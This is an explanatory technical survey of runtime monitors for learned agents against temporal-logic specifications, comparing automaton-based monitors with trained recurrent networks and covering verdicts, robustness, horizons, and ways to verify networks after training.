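# Runtime Monitoring of Learned Agents Against Temporal-Logic Specifications, Compared with Plain Recurrent Networks

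## What a runtime monitor checks and what it can know

Runtime monitoring, also called runtime verification, checks a system against a specification while the system runs. A monitor reads the system's behaviour one step at a time and reports whether a stated property is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The property is usually a formula in temporal logic, which has operators for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The term "runtime verification" dates from a workshop in 2001, and early monitors checked ordinary software. Many newer ones check agents that run on a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that comes from training on data or reward. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons for caution about such policies in robots: they are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations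 unlike their training data, and an adversary can make them fail by tampering with their inputs.

An engineer can obtain a monitor for such an agent in two ways. One is to compute it from the formula, which yields a small machine whose verdicts are correct by construction. The other is to collect example runs, label them, and train a recurrent neural network (a network with a memory that it updates at every step) to reproduce the labels. Researchers have also combined the two. No learned monitor can be more accurate than the computed one as long as the computed one has everything the formula refers to. If the formula depends on the future, on a sensor that the monitor lacks, or on a statement such as "a pedestrian is near" that has to be inferred from a camera image, the calculation lacks information it needs, and learning may be the only practical way to fill it in.

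### Traces, propositions and temporal operators

For example, a robot in a maze might have to stay off hazardous squares until it reaches a goal square. Each run produces a trace, which is the sequence of the robot's states, one per time step. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at a single step. The formula "safe until goal" expresses the requirement using two propositions, "safe" (the robot is not on a hazardous square) and "goal" (the robot is on the goal square).

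Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, gives such formulas an exact meaning. "Next φ" holds at a step if φ holds at the following step. "Always φ" holds if φ holds now and at every later step, and "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or at some later step. "φ until ψ" holds at step t if ψ holds at some step i, at or after t, and φ holds at every step from t up to but not including i. In the maze, a robot that stays safe forever without reaching the goal therefore fails "safe until goal". The step on which it reaches the goal need not be safe, so a designer who wants that step to be safe too would write "safe until (goal and safe)".

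These operators can be combined to express fairly rich requirements. For example, one short formula in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues requires an office robot to visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while the room is busy, and reach the break room at least once.

Standard LTL interprets formulas over infinite traces, while a variant called LTLf interprets them over complete finite traces. Suppose an episode in the maze ends after 100 safe steps without the robot reaching the goal. Under LTLf, the robot has satisfied "always safe" but violated "safe until goal", because the trace is complete. If the same 100 steps are only the beginning of a longer run, neither conclusion follows.

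### Proof before deployment, and why it is not enough

Ideally, we would know before deployment that a policy satisfies its formula on every possible run. Model checking, the classical method, tests this on a model of the system. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies it to agents controlled by recurrent networks. The method first computes upper and lower bounds step by step through the network and its environment. This is fast, but the bounds are loose: in the paper's worked example, an output that always stays at 0 gets upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 over the first three steps. When the bounds can't decide the question, the method uses an exact optimisation solver. For a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, deciding whether the lander's tilt stays within a limit took 0.1 seconds or less for one step ahead and 396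 to 553 seconds for ten. In a pole-balancing task, the method proved that a controller with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole up indefinitely, in under 12 seconds per check, but with one layer of 32 units two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second limit. These proofs also apply only to an approximation of the simulators, because the method cannot directly handle the trigonometric functions in their equations, and the general problem with unbounded formulas is undecidable. A monitor checks only the current run, but it needs no model of the system and works for a policy of any size, whereas these proofs were limited to small networks. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes the usual way to use a monitor: it detects an anomaly, and a recovery mechanism then returns the system to safe, if reduced, operation.

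### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

While the robot is moving, the monitor has only a prefix of the trace, so the standard approach is to allow three verdicts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the usual rule, under which the verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula, "violated" if no continuation does, and "unknown" otherwise. They also explain that LTLf is the wrong tool here because it evaluates completed traces, and the robot's behaviour continues beyond the observed prefix.

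How often a monitor reaches a verdict other than "unknown" depends on the formula. Every violation of a safety property such as "always safe" shows up in some finite prefix, because once the robot has stepped on a hazard, nothing later can repair it. But no finite prefix can confirm "always safe", since the next step might be the bad one. For a property such as "eventually goal", every success shows up in a finite prefix, but no finite prefix can prove failure. The literature calls this second kind a co-safety or guarantee property, though "goal property" is a plainer name.

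Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, classifies "until" formulas in general as goal properties. This includes "safe until goal", although it looks like a mixture of safety and goal properties. The monitor can give a final verdict if the robot reaches the goal after only safe steps, which satisfies the formula, or steps on a hazard first, which violates it. But a robot that circles safely forever also violates the formula, and no finite prefix reveals this, so the monitor outputs "unknown" for as long as it runs. In practice, designers avoid this by adding a deadline, such as "safe until goal, within 50 steps".

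For some formulas, a monitor can never reach a firm verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged". Whatever has happened so far, the future may contain endless requests with no acknowledgement, which violates the formula, or endless acknowledgements, which satisfies it. Every prefix therefore gets the verdict "unknown". A trained network could still output "satisfied" or "violated" on such a prefix, but that output would be a guess about the future. One logic makes such guesses explicit. It keeps the two firm verdicts but replaces "unknown" with "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the formula under LTLf if it ended now. A presumptive verdict may change at the next step.

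### The monitor as a three-state machine

For "safe until goal", the monitor is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace step by step. Its three states are "undecided", "satisfied" and "violated", and it starts in "undecided". At each step in that state, it moves to "satisfied" if "goal" is true, stays in "undecided" if only "safe" is true, and moves to "violated" if both are false. It never leaves "satisfied" or "violated". The verdict at each step is the current state, with "undecided" reported as "unknown".

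The table runs this machine on six steps, and then again on a copy of the trace in which step 3 is unsafe.

| Step | Safe | Goal | Verdict | Verdict if step 3 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | yes | no | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | yes | no | unknown | violated |
| 4 | yes | no | unknown | violated |
| 5 | yes | yes | satisfied | violated |
| 6 | no | no | satisfied | violated |

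In the original run, the robot wanders onto a hazard at step 6, but the verdict stays at "satisfied" because the formula does not restrict what happens after the goal. In the altered run, the robot reaches the goal at step 5, but the verdict stays at "violated". Bollig proves in general that once a monitor of this kind outputs "satisfied" or "violated", no further observation changes the verdict.

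A monitor can be built automatically from the formula it checks. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues illustrate the standard construction with "p until q" in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*. The construction translates the formula and its negation into two automata over infinite traces, marks the dead ends in each (states from which no accepting run remains), makes both automata deterministic, and runs them side by side. If the automaton for the negation reaches a dead end, no continuation can violate the formula and the verdict is "satisfied". If the automaton for the formula reaches one, the verdict is "violated". The monitor gives its verdict at the first step where the trace so far determines it.

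A monitor can also reach the same verdicts by rewriting the formula as the trace comes in, a technique called formula progression. "Safe until goal" is equivalent to "goal, or else safe now and (safe until goal) from the next step". At each step, the monitor inserts the current truth values and simplifies. If "goal" is true, the whole formula becomes "true". If only "safe" is true, it becomes "safe until goal" again, which must then hold from the next step. If neither is true, it becomes "false". These three results correspond to the three states of the automaton. Amjad and colleagues prove that formula progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided that the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. A weaker simplifier delays the verdicts. Some formulas also grow exponentially as the monitor rewrites them.

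The dependence on the simplifier points to a difficulty for any monitor that computes its verdict from the verdicts on the formula's parts. For example, "eventually goal, or eventually not goal" holds before the robot has moved, because the first state must be one or the other, yet each half is still unknown. In "eventually goal, or eventually at the charging point", both halves are also unknown, but so is the whole formula. Both cases give a truth table for "or" the same inputs, so no table can return the right answer for both. Kleene's three-valued connectives, the usual tables with "unknown" as an added value, return "unknown" in each case. A monitor that uses them is therefore cautious and can return "unknown" when the evidence already supports a verdict.

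So far we have asked whether the formula holds from the first step of the run. A monitor can also judge, at every step, whether the formula holds from that step. In the original trace, "safe until goal" holds when judged from any of steps 1 to 5 and fails when judged from step 6, where the robot is on a hazard and away from the goal. Kallwies and colleagues recommend judging each step afresh when the monitor's job is to raise an alarm wherever something is wrong, for instance whenever a robot is too close to an object, because a monitor that judges only the first step has nothing more to report after its first violation. For formulas about the future, a finite machine can judge the first step, but no fixed amount of memory is enough in general to judge every step. Any comparison with a trained network must take this difference into account, because predicting labels for the first step is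 quite a different task from predicting labels for every step.

So far we have assumed that the monitor sees every proposition and has no model of the system. Bollig treats the more general case, in which the monitor has a partial view and may have a model. The verdict is then "satisfied" if the formula holds on all runs of the model that agree with what the monitor has seen. A partial view can weaken the monitor, and a model can strengthen it. In one of Bollig's examples, an error that the monitor can't see always comes with a recovery signal that it can, so seeing the signal is as good as seeing the error. In another, the system eventually performs exactly one of two actions, an error or a harmless one, and afterwards does neither. Once the monitor sees the harmless action, it can declare "no error ever" satisfied. Without the model it could never do so, because an error might still occur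 later. A recurrent network can presumably learn such regularities from example runs without a written model, but it has no guarantee that they will hold.

### Signals, robustness and the horizon

Robots mostly produce numbers, such as distances, speeds and angles. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adapts LTL to them. Its propositions, which this literature often calls predicates, are tests of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the signal's value, and its temporal operators carry time bounds, as in "always within the next 3 steps". An STL formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it. The size of the number is the margin of satisfaction or violation. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run stays at least 0.048 below the limit and has robustness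 +0.048. The other exceeds the limit by up to 0.198 and has robustness −0.198.

The rules for computing robustness follow the structure of the formula:

- For a predicate f(x) ≥ 0 at step t, the robustness is the value f(x(t)).
- For "not φ", it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values; for "φ or ψ", the larger.
- For "always φ" over a window of steps, it is the minimum of φ's robustness over the window; for "eventually φ", the maximum.
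- For "φ until ψ", take each step in the window as a candidate for the arrival of ψ, compute the smaller of ψ's robustness there and φ's lowest robustness on the way, and keep the best candidate.

A minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a signal that dips below the limit once can have the same robustness as one that stays below it throughout. The minimum also compares quantities in different units directly, so a specification such as "at least half a metre away and tilted by less than ten degrees" needs some rescaling before its robustness is very informative.

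Suppose the robot has a distance sensor and must stay at least 0.5 metres from any obstacle "always within the next 3 steps". The predicate is distance − 0.5 ≥ 0. The window covers the present step and the next three, so the robustness at step t is the minimum of distance − 0.5 over those four steps.

| Step | Distance (m) | Margin | Robustness at this step | Exact from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | step 4 |
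| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | step 5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | step 6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | step 7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | open | step 8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | open | step 9 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | open | step 10 |

At step 1 the four margins are 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the formula holds with 0.4 to spare. At step 2 they are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, so the formula fails, even though the robot is 1.4 metres from the nearest obstacle and nothing in the sensor reading is wrong. The violation comes three steps later, at step 5. The formula's horizon is 3, meaning that its truth at the present step can depend on the next three steps.

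The horizon follows from the formula's structure. A predicate has horizon 0. "And", "or" and "not" add nothing, "next" adds 1, and a temporal operator with window [a, b] adds b to the largest horizon inside it. If φ is a predicate, "always within 3 steps, eventually within 5 steps, φ" therefore has a horizon of 3 + 5 = 8. "Safe until goal" without a deadline has no finite horizon.

A causal monitor uses only what it has observed up to the present step, and any monitor on a running robot is causal. For a formula with a horizon of 3, such a monitor cannot in general compute the exact verdict for step t at step t.

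A monitor can delay its verdict until every value it needs is available. Yamaguchi and colleagues postpone the verdict for step t to step t + h, where h is the horizon. Their tool does this by rewriting the formula to refer to the past. For example, "if a request is high now, a grant is high within the next 5 steps" becomes "if a request was high 5 steps ago, a grant has been high at some point since". The verdict is exact but arrives h steps late, which is three steps in the robot's case.

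The monitor can output "unknown" until the observed values determine the verdict. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) do this by computing an interval that contains every robustness value still possible. Suppose the sensor's range is 0 to 5 metres, so that any future margin lies between −0.5 and 4.5. For the formula at step 3, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.6 when step 3 arrives, and from −0.5 to 0.4 one step later. Both intervals contain zero, so the verdict is "unknown". At step 5 the margin is −0.2, which narrows the interval to between −0.5 and −0.2, and the verdict becomes "violated" one step before the window closes. If the robot had stayed clear, the monitor could not have output "satisfied" early, because in this example the lower bound stays at −0.5 until the last value arrives. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal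 Logic* (2023) treats a three-verdict monitor of this kind as the classic one. Deshmukh and colleagues also used early verdicts to stop simulation runs as soon as the outcome was certain, which saved 10 to 20 percent of simulation time in most of their experiments, with less than 1 percent overhead.

The monitor can also predict the missing values and evaluate the formula on the completed signal. This is the only option that gives warning while the robot still appears fine. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the result carries no formal guarantee while data are missing. A predictor with a calibrated error margin, such as one from conformal prediction, offers a statistical guarantee instead of a logical one.

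### Recurrent networks as monitors

A recurrent network is causal by design. The simplest kind, the Elman network, also called a plain or vanilla recurrent network, keeps one vector h of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every step from the new input x and the old vector:

h(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b)

y(t) = softmax(V·h(t) + c)

Training adjusts the weights, which are the matrices W, U and V and the vectors b and c. Tanh maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1, and softmax turns the output into one probability for each verdict. The equations contain no temporal operators such as "until" or "always". To make the network behave like the three-state machine, training has to find weights under which some pattern in h represents "violated" and persists through every later step.

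An Elman network has trouble retaining early events because each update rewrites the whole vector, and traces of those events tend to fade. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network adds a separate memory cell with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) gets a similar effect with two gates and no separate cell, by blending the old vector with a proposed new one. An experiment that compares a logic-based monitor only with an Elman network therefore uses the weakest baseline of the three.

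Training a recurrent network as a monitor starts with recording complete runs. An exact evaluator labels them offline, when it can look as far ahead in each trace as the specification requires. The network then reads each run from the start, one step at a time, and backpropagation through time adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. If the labels are robustness values, the network outputs a number instead of a set of probabilities, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

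What the network learns depends on its labels. In the six-step trace above, if each label records the verdict on the prefix so far, the first four labels are "unknown" and the last two are "satisfied". A network that fits these labels imitates the automaton that produced them, so it can at best match the automaton. If each label instead records the final outcome, all six are "satisfied", and the network must forecast at step 1 what the robot will do by step 5, which no automaton built from the formula can do. A forecasting network and an exact monitor that outputs "unknown" are therefore performing different tasks, and comparing their outputs does not show which is better at either one.

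### Measuring a monitor

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the labels, and it can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain a violation. A monitor that never raises an alarm is useless, but it is right on 950 runs, so its accuracy is 95 percent. A second monitor that catches 40 of the 50 violations and raises false alarms on 20 other runs has an accuracy of 97 percent, only two percentage points higher.

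For this reason, it helps to count the two kinds of error separately. A false alarm is an alarm on a run, or at a step, where the property holds, and a missed violation is a violation that raises no alarm. The second monitor has a false-alarm rate of 20 in 950, about 2 percent, and misses 10 of 50 violations, or 20 percent. Most learned monitors have a threshold that trades one error for the other, so a single pair of error rates describes the monitor at only one setting.

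Lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the violation it warns of. In the distance example, the robot comes too close at step 5. A predicting monitor that raises the alarm at step 3 has a lead time of two steps, which may be enough for the robot to brake. The delaying monitor gives its verdict on step 2 only at step 5, when the robot is already too close. Its lead time is therefore zero, even though it is perfectly accurate.

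Abstention, or answering "unknown", complicates all of these figures. A monitor that answers only in easy cases can be right every time and still leave most of the run without a verdict. Its accuracy means little without the share of steps on which it abstained. A comparison with a network that must answer at every step should either count the abstentions or score both monitors on the same steps.

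## Can a plain recurrent network learn a temporal-logic property?

The easiest test for a plain recurrent network gives it the value of every proposition in the formula at every step and lets it read the whole word (a sequence of symbols, one per time step) before answering. An automaton computed from the formula solves this task perfectly, so the test measures how close a trained network can get. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) ran this test with Elman networks in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*. The networks were perfect or nearly perfect on 25 of 27 formulas, but the two failures matter a good deal for monitoring.

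### Writing an infinite trace as a finite string

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a network can read only finite ones. Pert and colleagues therefore use traces that eventually repeat, which consist of a finite beginning u followed by a block v that recurs forever. They write such a trace as u, then a separator symbol, then v. Any two different LTL properties disagree on at least one of these traces, so the restriction still allows them to be told apart.

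The string "request, separator, acknowledgement, request" represents a request at step 1, followed by acknowledgements and new requests alternating forever. It satisfies the formula "every request is eventually acknowledged". If the repeating block after the separator were just "request", the string would violate the formula. Two propositions allow four different symbols at each step, and the separator brings the total to five. With n propositions, there are 2ⁿ + 1 symbols.

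The labels come from Büchi automata, which read infinite words and accept those that take them through an accepting state infinitely often. The tool Spot builds one from each formula. The automaton for the request formula needs only two states, an accepting one for "nothing pending" and another for "pending". To label a string, the researchers run the automaton on u, then find the cycle it enters as it reads v repeatedly. The trace satisfies the formula if that cycle contains an accepting state. They used only formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes properties such as "the robot eventually stays in the charging area for good".

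This encoding makes the task quite different from monitoring. A monitor can only return "unknown" on the request formula. The network can return a definite answer because v specifies the entire future, but a robot in operation supplies no v.

### Results on words longer than the training words

The 27 tasks come from two established benchmarks. Four describe the safe behaviour of lifts, and 23 describe traffic-light controllers and arbiters, which are circuits that share out access to a resource. The automata have between 3 and 105 states. The researchers excluded automata with more than 200 states because generating sample words from them was too slow, not because of problems with training.

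Each network has one layer of 256 hidden units. Training took 100,000 steps, each with 256 freshly generated words of length 2 to 64, or about 25.6 million words per task. The test used 512 words at every length from 2 to 512. Test words longer than 64 show whether the rule a network learned still works beyond the training lengths, which is called length generalization.

| Accuracy on lengths 65 to 512 | Tasks | Mean accuracy on those lengths |
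|---|---|---|
| Above 99.9% | 23 | 100.0% |
| 98 to 99.9% | 2 | 99.8% |
| Below 90% | 2 | 79.1% |

On words of length up to 64, mean accuracy was 100.0 percent in all three groups, including the failures. A developer who tested only on new words of the training lengths would have found nothing wrong with any of the 27 networks.

Accuracy on long words showed no significant correlation with the number of states in the automaton (r = 0.115, p = 0.567). This suggests that larger automata are not much harder to learn, at least up to about a hundred states. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because accuracy was at its ceiling on 23 of the 27 tasks and so varied little. The size of the trained weights rose with the number of states (r = 0.880).

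On the two failed tasks, the networks averaged 81.5 and 76.8 percent accuracy on long words. One network was perfect up to a length of about 345 and the other up to about 300. Beyond that, both dropped sharply to 50 percent, which is what guessing achieves when half the words satisfy the formula. The averages therefore depend mainly on the longest length tested. If the test had continued to length 1,000 and both networks had stayed at chance, they would have averaged roughly 65 and 63 percent.

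Training on these two tasks was also unstable. On validation words of length 512, one network reached 100 percent accuracy and later fell to 50, while the other fluctuated between 50 and 100 percent throughout. Since both networks worked at length 512 at some point in training, a developer who validated on long words and kept the best version might have avoided both failures.

### Why the two failures matter for a monitor

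Both failed tasks have an automaton with an accepting sink, which is an accepting state that the automaton never leaves. Once a word reaches this state, the answer is fixed, and the network has to retain that answer through every later symbol. Pert and colleagues hypothesize that this caused the failures. Testing the hypothesis would require knowing how many of the 25 successful tasks also have such a state.

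If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for monitoring, because a monitor's two firm verdicts are such states. For example, a violation verdict reached at step 3 must still hold at step 3,000. The arbiter and traffic-light tasks used negated formulas, so an accepting sink in those tasks presumably represents an irreparable violation of the original specification.

An automaton holds a verdict by staying in the same state, but an Elman network has to reproduce it in every update of its hidden vector. Some weights make this possible. For example, a single hidden unit that feeds back its own previous value with weight 3 settles near +0.995 or −0.995 and stays there as long as the opposing input from the rest of the network remains below about 1.3. With weight 1 and no other input, a starting value of 1 shrinks to about 0.15 after 64 steps and 0.05 after 512. The output layer can still read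 the verdict from either unit on words of up to 64 symbols, so training on them does little to favor the unit that keeps its value. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a network can be perfect on every training length and still lose the verdict on longer words.

At ten steps per second, a robot reaches step 300 after half a minute.

### How far the result carries over

Pert and colleagues trained each network with a single random seed. With another seed, training might have succeeded on the two failed tasks and failed on some of the others, so 2 in 27 is only a rough estimate of how often training fails.

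The networks also gave only one output per word, after the last symbol, and never had to output "unknown". They were therefore not trained to give a verdict at every step, as a monitor must.

Most of the test sets had about equal numbers of satisfying and violating words because the researchers discarded surplus words and steered the sampling away from sinks. In practice, violations are usually rare. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation and a network is wrong on 0.2 percent of runs of either kind, about the error rate on the two near-perfect tasks, it will raise about two false alarms for every real violation.

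Pert and colleagues had to build the exact automaton to produce the training words and their labels, so anyone who can repeat the experiment already has a checker that makes no mistakes. The network therefore offers nothing as a plain replacement for the automaton in this setting. The case for it is that it is differentiable, meaning that a small change in its weights or inputs changes its output smoothly, which other learning systems can use. They mention monitors inside reinforcement learning and gradient-based search in model checking as possible uses.

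### Calculating the weights from the formula

An engineer can avoid the risks of training a recurrent network by calculating its weights instead. This is how RuleRunner, a monitoring system developed at the University of Turin and City University London, was made into a network. Perotti and Boella (2013) introduced it as a system of rules in *RuleRunner technical report*. Perotti, Boella and d'Avila Garcez then translated the rules into a recurrent network in *Scalable Process Monitoring Through Rules and Neural Networks*.

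RuleRunner uses two kinds of rules. Evaluation rules work out whether each part of the formula is true, false or undecided at the current step, starting with the smallest parts. Reactivation rules determine which parts to monitor at the next step. The table follows the rules through a short trace for the formula "a or eventually b", which holds if a is true at step 1 or b is true at any step.

| Step | Observed | Parts under watch | Result of the evaluation rules |
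|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a; b; "eventually b"; the whole formula | a false, b false, "eventually b" undecided; the whole undecided, and from now on dependent on its right half only |
| 2 | a | b; "eventually b"; the whole formula (right half) | b false, "eventually b" undecided; the whole undecided |
| 3 | b and d | b; "eventually b"; the whole formula (right half) | b true, "eventually b" true; the whole satisfied |

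At step 2 the proposition a is true, but no rule for a is still active, so the observation has no effect. This is correct, because the formula refers to a only at step 1. It works because the note "right half only" records that a has already failed, without storing the earlier steps. If the trace had ended before b occurred, an end marker would have changed "eventually b" from undecided to false, making the whole formula false.

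Perotti, Boella and d'Avila Garcez (2014), in *Runtime Verification Through Forward Chaining*, prove by induction on the formula that RuleRunner's final verdict agrees with LTL on finite traces. The number of rules grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. Before the final verdict, however, RuleRunner leaves "always safe, or eventually not safe" undecided for as long as the robot is safe, even though the formula is true of every trace. This is the usual weakness of monitors that combine the verdicts on a formula's parts.

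The translation into a network creates one hidden neuron for each rule. For example, one rule is that if a is under watch and does not occur, then a is false. Its hidden neuron has a positive connection from the input "a under watch", a negative one from the input "a observed", and a connection to the output "a is false". The translation sets weights and thresholds so that a hidden neuron fires only when all conditions of its rule hold, and an output neuron fires when at least one hidden neuron connected to it fires. Recurrent connections then carry the outputs back to the inputs.

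This network updates repeatedly within each time step until its values settle, whereas an ordinary recurrent network updates once. The formula "a or eventually b" takes three passes, one for a and b, one for "eventually b" and one for the whole formula. During these passes, other neurons keep copying the observations and the list of subformulas being monitored so that they aren't lost. A switch neuron then turns the evaluation rules off and the reactivation rules on for one pass to set up the next time step.

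Because the neurons implement exact rules, stored values do not fade, and the trace can be any length. In tests on randomly generated formulas, the time per step grew with the size of the formula but not with the length of the trace. Going from 2 to 32 mentions of propositions made the basic version of the network 16 times slower, a version with sparse matrices about 4 times slower, and a version on a graphics processor about 1.5 times slower. The tests did not include an automaton, the usual kind of monitor, so they don't show that a network is faster than one.

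The stronger reason to use the network form is that it can be trained later. Perotti and colleagues describe a security monitor that raises an alarm when a user logs in twice without logging out in between. In a computer lab where people use several machines at once, most of these alarms are false, and the security manager would like to make an exception for the lab without rewriting the formula. *Neural-Symbolic Monitoring and Adaptation* (Perotti, d'Avila Garcez and Boella, 2015) presents a method for making such changes one operator at a time. The manager relabels the traces that the monitor got wrong. For each operator in the formula, the method works backwards from the desired verdict to the value the operator should have produced, and retrains only that operator's part of the network. It then keeps the single change that works best.

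In one of the paper's two examples, the monitor starts with "a or b" and the labels follow "a and b". Accuracy before training is 49.9 percent. Retraining only the neurons for a raises it to 76.5 percent, and retraining only those for b raises it to 73.4 percent. Retraining the "or" raises it to 100 percent and changes only the rules for entries where the truth tables for "or" and "and" differ, so the result can still be read as a formula. In the other example, the method turns "a until b" into "eventually b", also with 100 percent accuracy. Both are toy problems in which the starting formula is wrong by one operator and the labels follow a formula exactly, so they give little evidence of how the method copes with a manager's inconsistent corrections.

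### Checking a network after training

Another option is to train the network in the ordinary way and then search systematically for its mistakes. These methods treat the network as a black box that accepts or rejects words, and they build on automata learning, which reconstructs an automaton from answers to queries. The best-known algorithm, L*, queries the network on many chosen words, builds an automaton that fits the answers, and compares the automaton with the network on a random sample of words. It then uses any disagreement to revise the automaton.

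Checking an automaton extracted from a recurrent network against a requirement can mislead, because the automaton may accept sequences that the network rejects. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) show this in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained an LSTM on action sequences from a model of a car's cruise control. The requirement limits when a brake action may occur; for instance, some acceleration must come first. At the loosest precision setting, four of five attempts to extract an automaton finished in time, and three of those automata violated the requirement. The faults lay in the extracted automata, since the network rejected every counterexample they produced, and a search through 2 million random sequences for each of the three found no real violation.

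Their alternative is to learn the set of mistakes directly, meaning the words that the network accepts but that violate the requirement. If the learned automaton accepts any word, a query must have found a real mistake, so the network certainly violates the requirement, and the method returns words that prove it. On the cruise-control network, the method found no mistakes in any run, and each run took less than a second.

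A counterexample can reveal a serious fault in a monitor that a test set misses. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) trained an LSTM to detect anomalies in the logs of a Hadoop file system, which stores large datasets across many machines. The LSTM was trained on normal logs, and a log counted as normal if the network gave it a high enough probability. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, the detector let no abnormal log through. The researchers then checked whether it would flag every log containing a message type that never occurs in the normal training logs. All runs found violations, the first after 1.3 to 5.6 seconds on average, depending on the precision setting. The learned automaton also showed that the detector could pass a log as normal when the unfamiliar message came within the first two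 entries.

An empty result is weaker, because it comes from random sampling. Mayr and colleagues state it as a "probably approximately correct" guarantee with two parameters. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, a word drawn at random is a mistake with probability at most ε. In round i of the algorithm, the required sample size is

m = (1/ε) · (i · ln 2 − ln δ)

For ε = δ = 0.01, the second round needs 600 words. If more than 1 percent of words were mistakes, the chance that 600 random words included none of them would be below 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024. The formula keeps this chance below δ/2ⁱ in round i, so the total over all rounds stays below δ.

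This still allows rare mistakes. With ε = 0.0001, a monitor that checks a million runs could be wrong on a hundred. More importantly, "rare" means rare in the distribution from which the method draws its words. A trained agent visits some situations repeatedly and others never, so a mistake that is rare among random words can be common in the agent's own traces. Someone trying to evade the monitor can also look for such mistakes and exploit them. Sampling from the agent's recorded behaviour would help with the difference in distributions but not with deliberate evasion.

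The guarantee also covers only the stated requirement. A network that rejects every word would pass the cruise-control check, because it never accepts a bad one. Verifying a monitor therefore requires checking for both missed violations and false alarms, and the method allows this because it can search any logical combination of networks and requirements. In one case, Mayr and colleagues directly compared two networks that had both passed a check against the same language and found that they were not equivalent, because one rejected the empty word.

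A set of counterexamples doesn't show what the network has learned instead of the intended formula. To find out, Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, extract an LTL formula from the network. Their tool, LEXR, uses a constraint solver to find the smallest formula that fits all the words collected so far, tests it against the network on random words, and repeats until it finds no disagreement. Users can also restrict the query to certain words, such as those that contain the symbol *b*.

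One LSTM, trained on the property "every a is immediately followed by b", with c as a third letter, scored 100 percent on its test set. But LEXR returned a different formula for it, which lets c's come between an a and its b. LEXR also found a 34-letter word that the network accepts even though the sixth letter, an a, is followed by c. The network had learned a looser rule than the intended one, and the test words had not exposed the difference, so it would have missed real violations if used as a monitor.

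LEXR does not always finish, and its guarantee applies only if the formula passes the random test. Some networks compute something that no LTL formula describes. On a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses, LEXR gave explanations with 100 percent accuracy for nine of twelve questions. On the other three it reached the 400-second limit every time, and the formulas it had by then agreed with the network on only 54 percent of test words on average. Those formulas were also short and easy to read, so a reader needs to know whether the run finished before relying on one. Automata extracted from the same network were more accurate on these three questions, but they averaged 44 or more states, which makes them hard for a person to interpret.

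## A three-valued logic circuit trained as a monitor

When a robot's sensor fails during a run, the monitoring software must substitute a number for the missing reading. A plain recurrent network has no number reserved for "unknown". Even if every input is zero, its bias terms b and c still shift the output, which can be a confident "satisfied". *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network built from three-valued logic gates, in which zero always means "unknown". The network is trained by gradient descent on labelled runs and then converted into a fixed logic circuit.

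The circuit is meant to forecast verdicts that depend on the next few steps, as other trained monitors do. This ability depends on training, and the networks in the previous section didn't need it because they read the whole word first. The circuit is also designed so that when it loses an input, its verdicts change to "unknown" instead of switching between true and false, which depends on a provable property of the gates.

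### Kleene's connectives and two orderings

The gates extend Stephen Kleene's three-valued logical connectives. Here −1 stands for false or violated, 0 for unknown, and +1 for true or satisfied. AND returns the smaller of its two inputs, OR returns the larger, and NOT reverses the sign.

| x | y | x AND y | x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
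| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues (2017) state the principle behind these tables in *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits*. If a gate gives the same answer for every way of replacing its unknown inputs with true or false, it outputs that answer. Otherwise it outputs 0, meaning unknown. "False AND unknown" is therefore false, because the result is false whichever value the unknown input takes, while "true AND unknown" is unknown.

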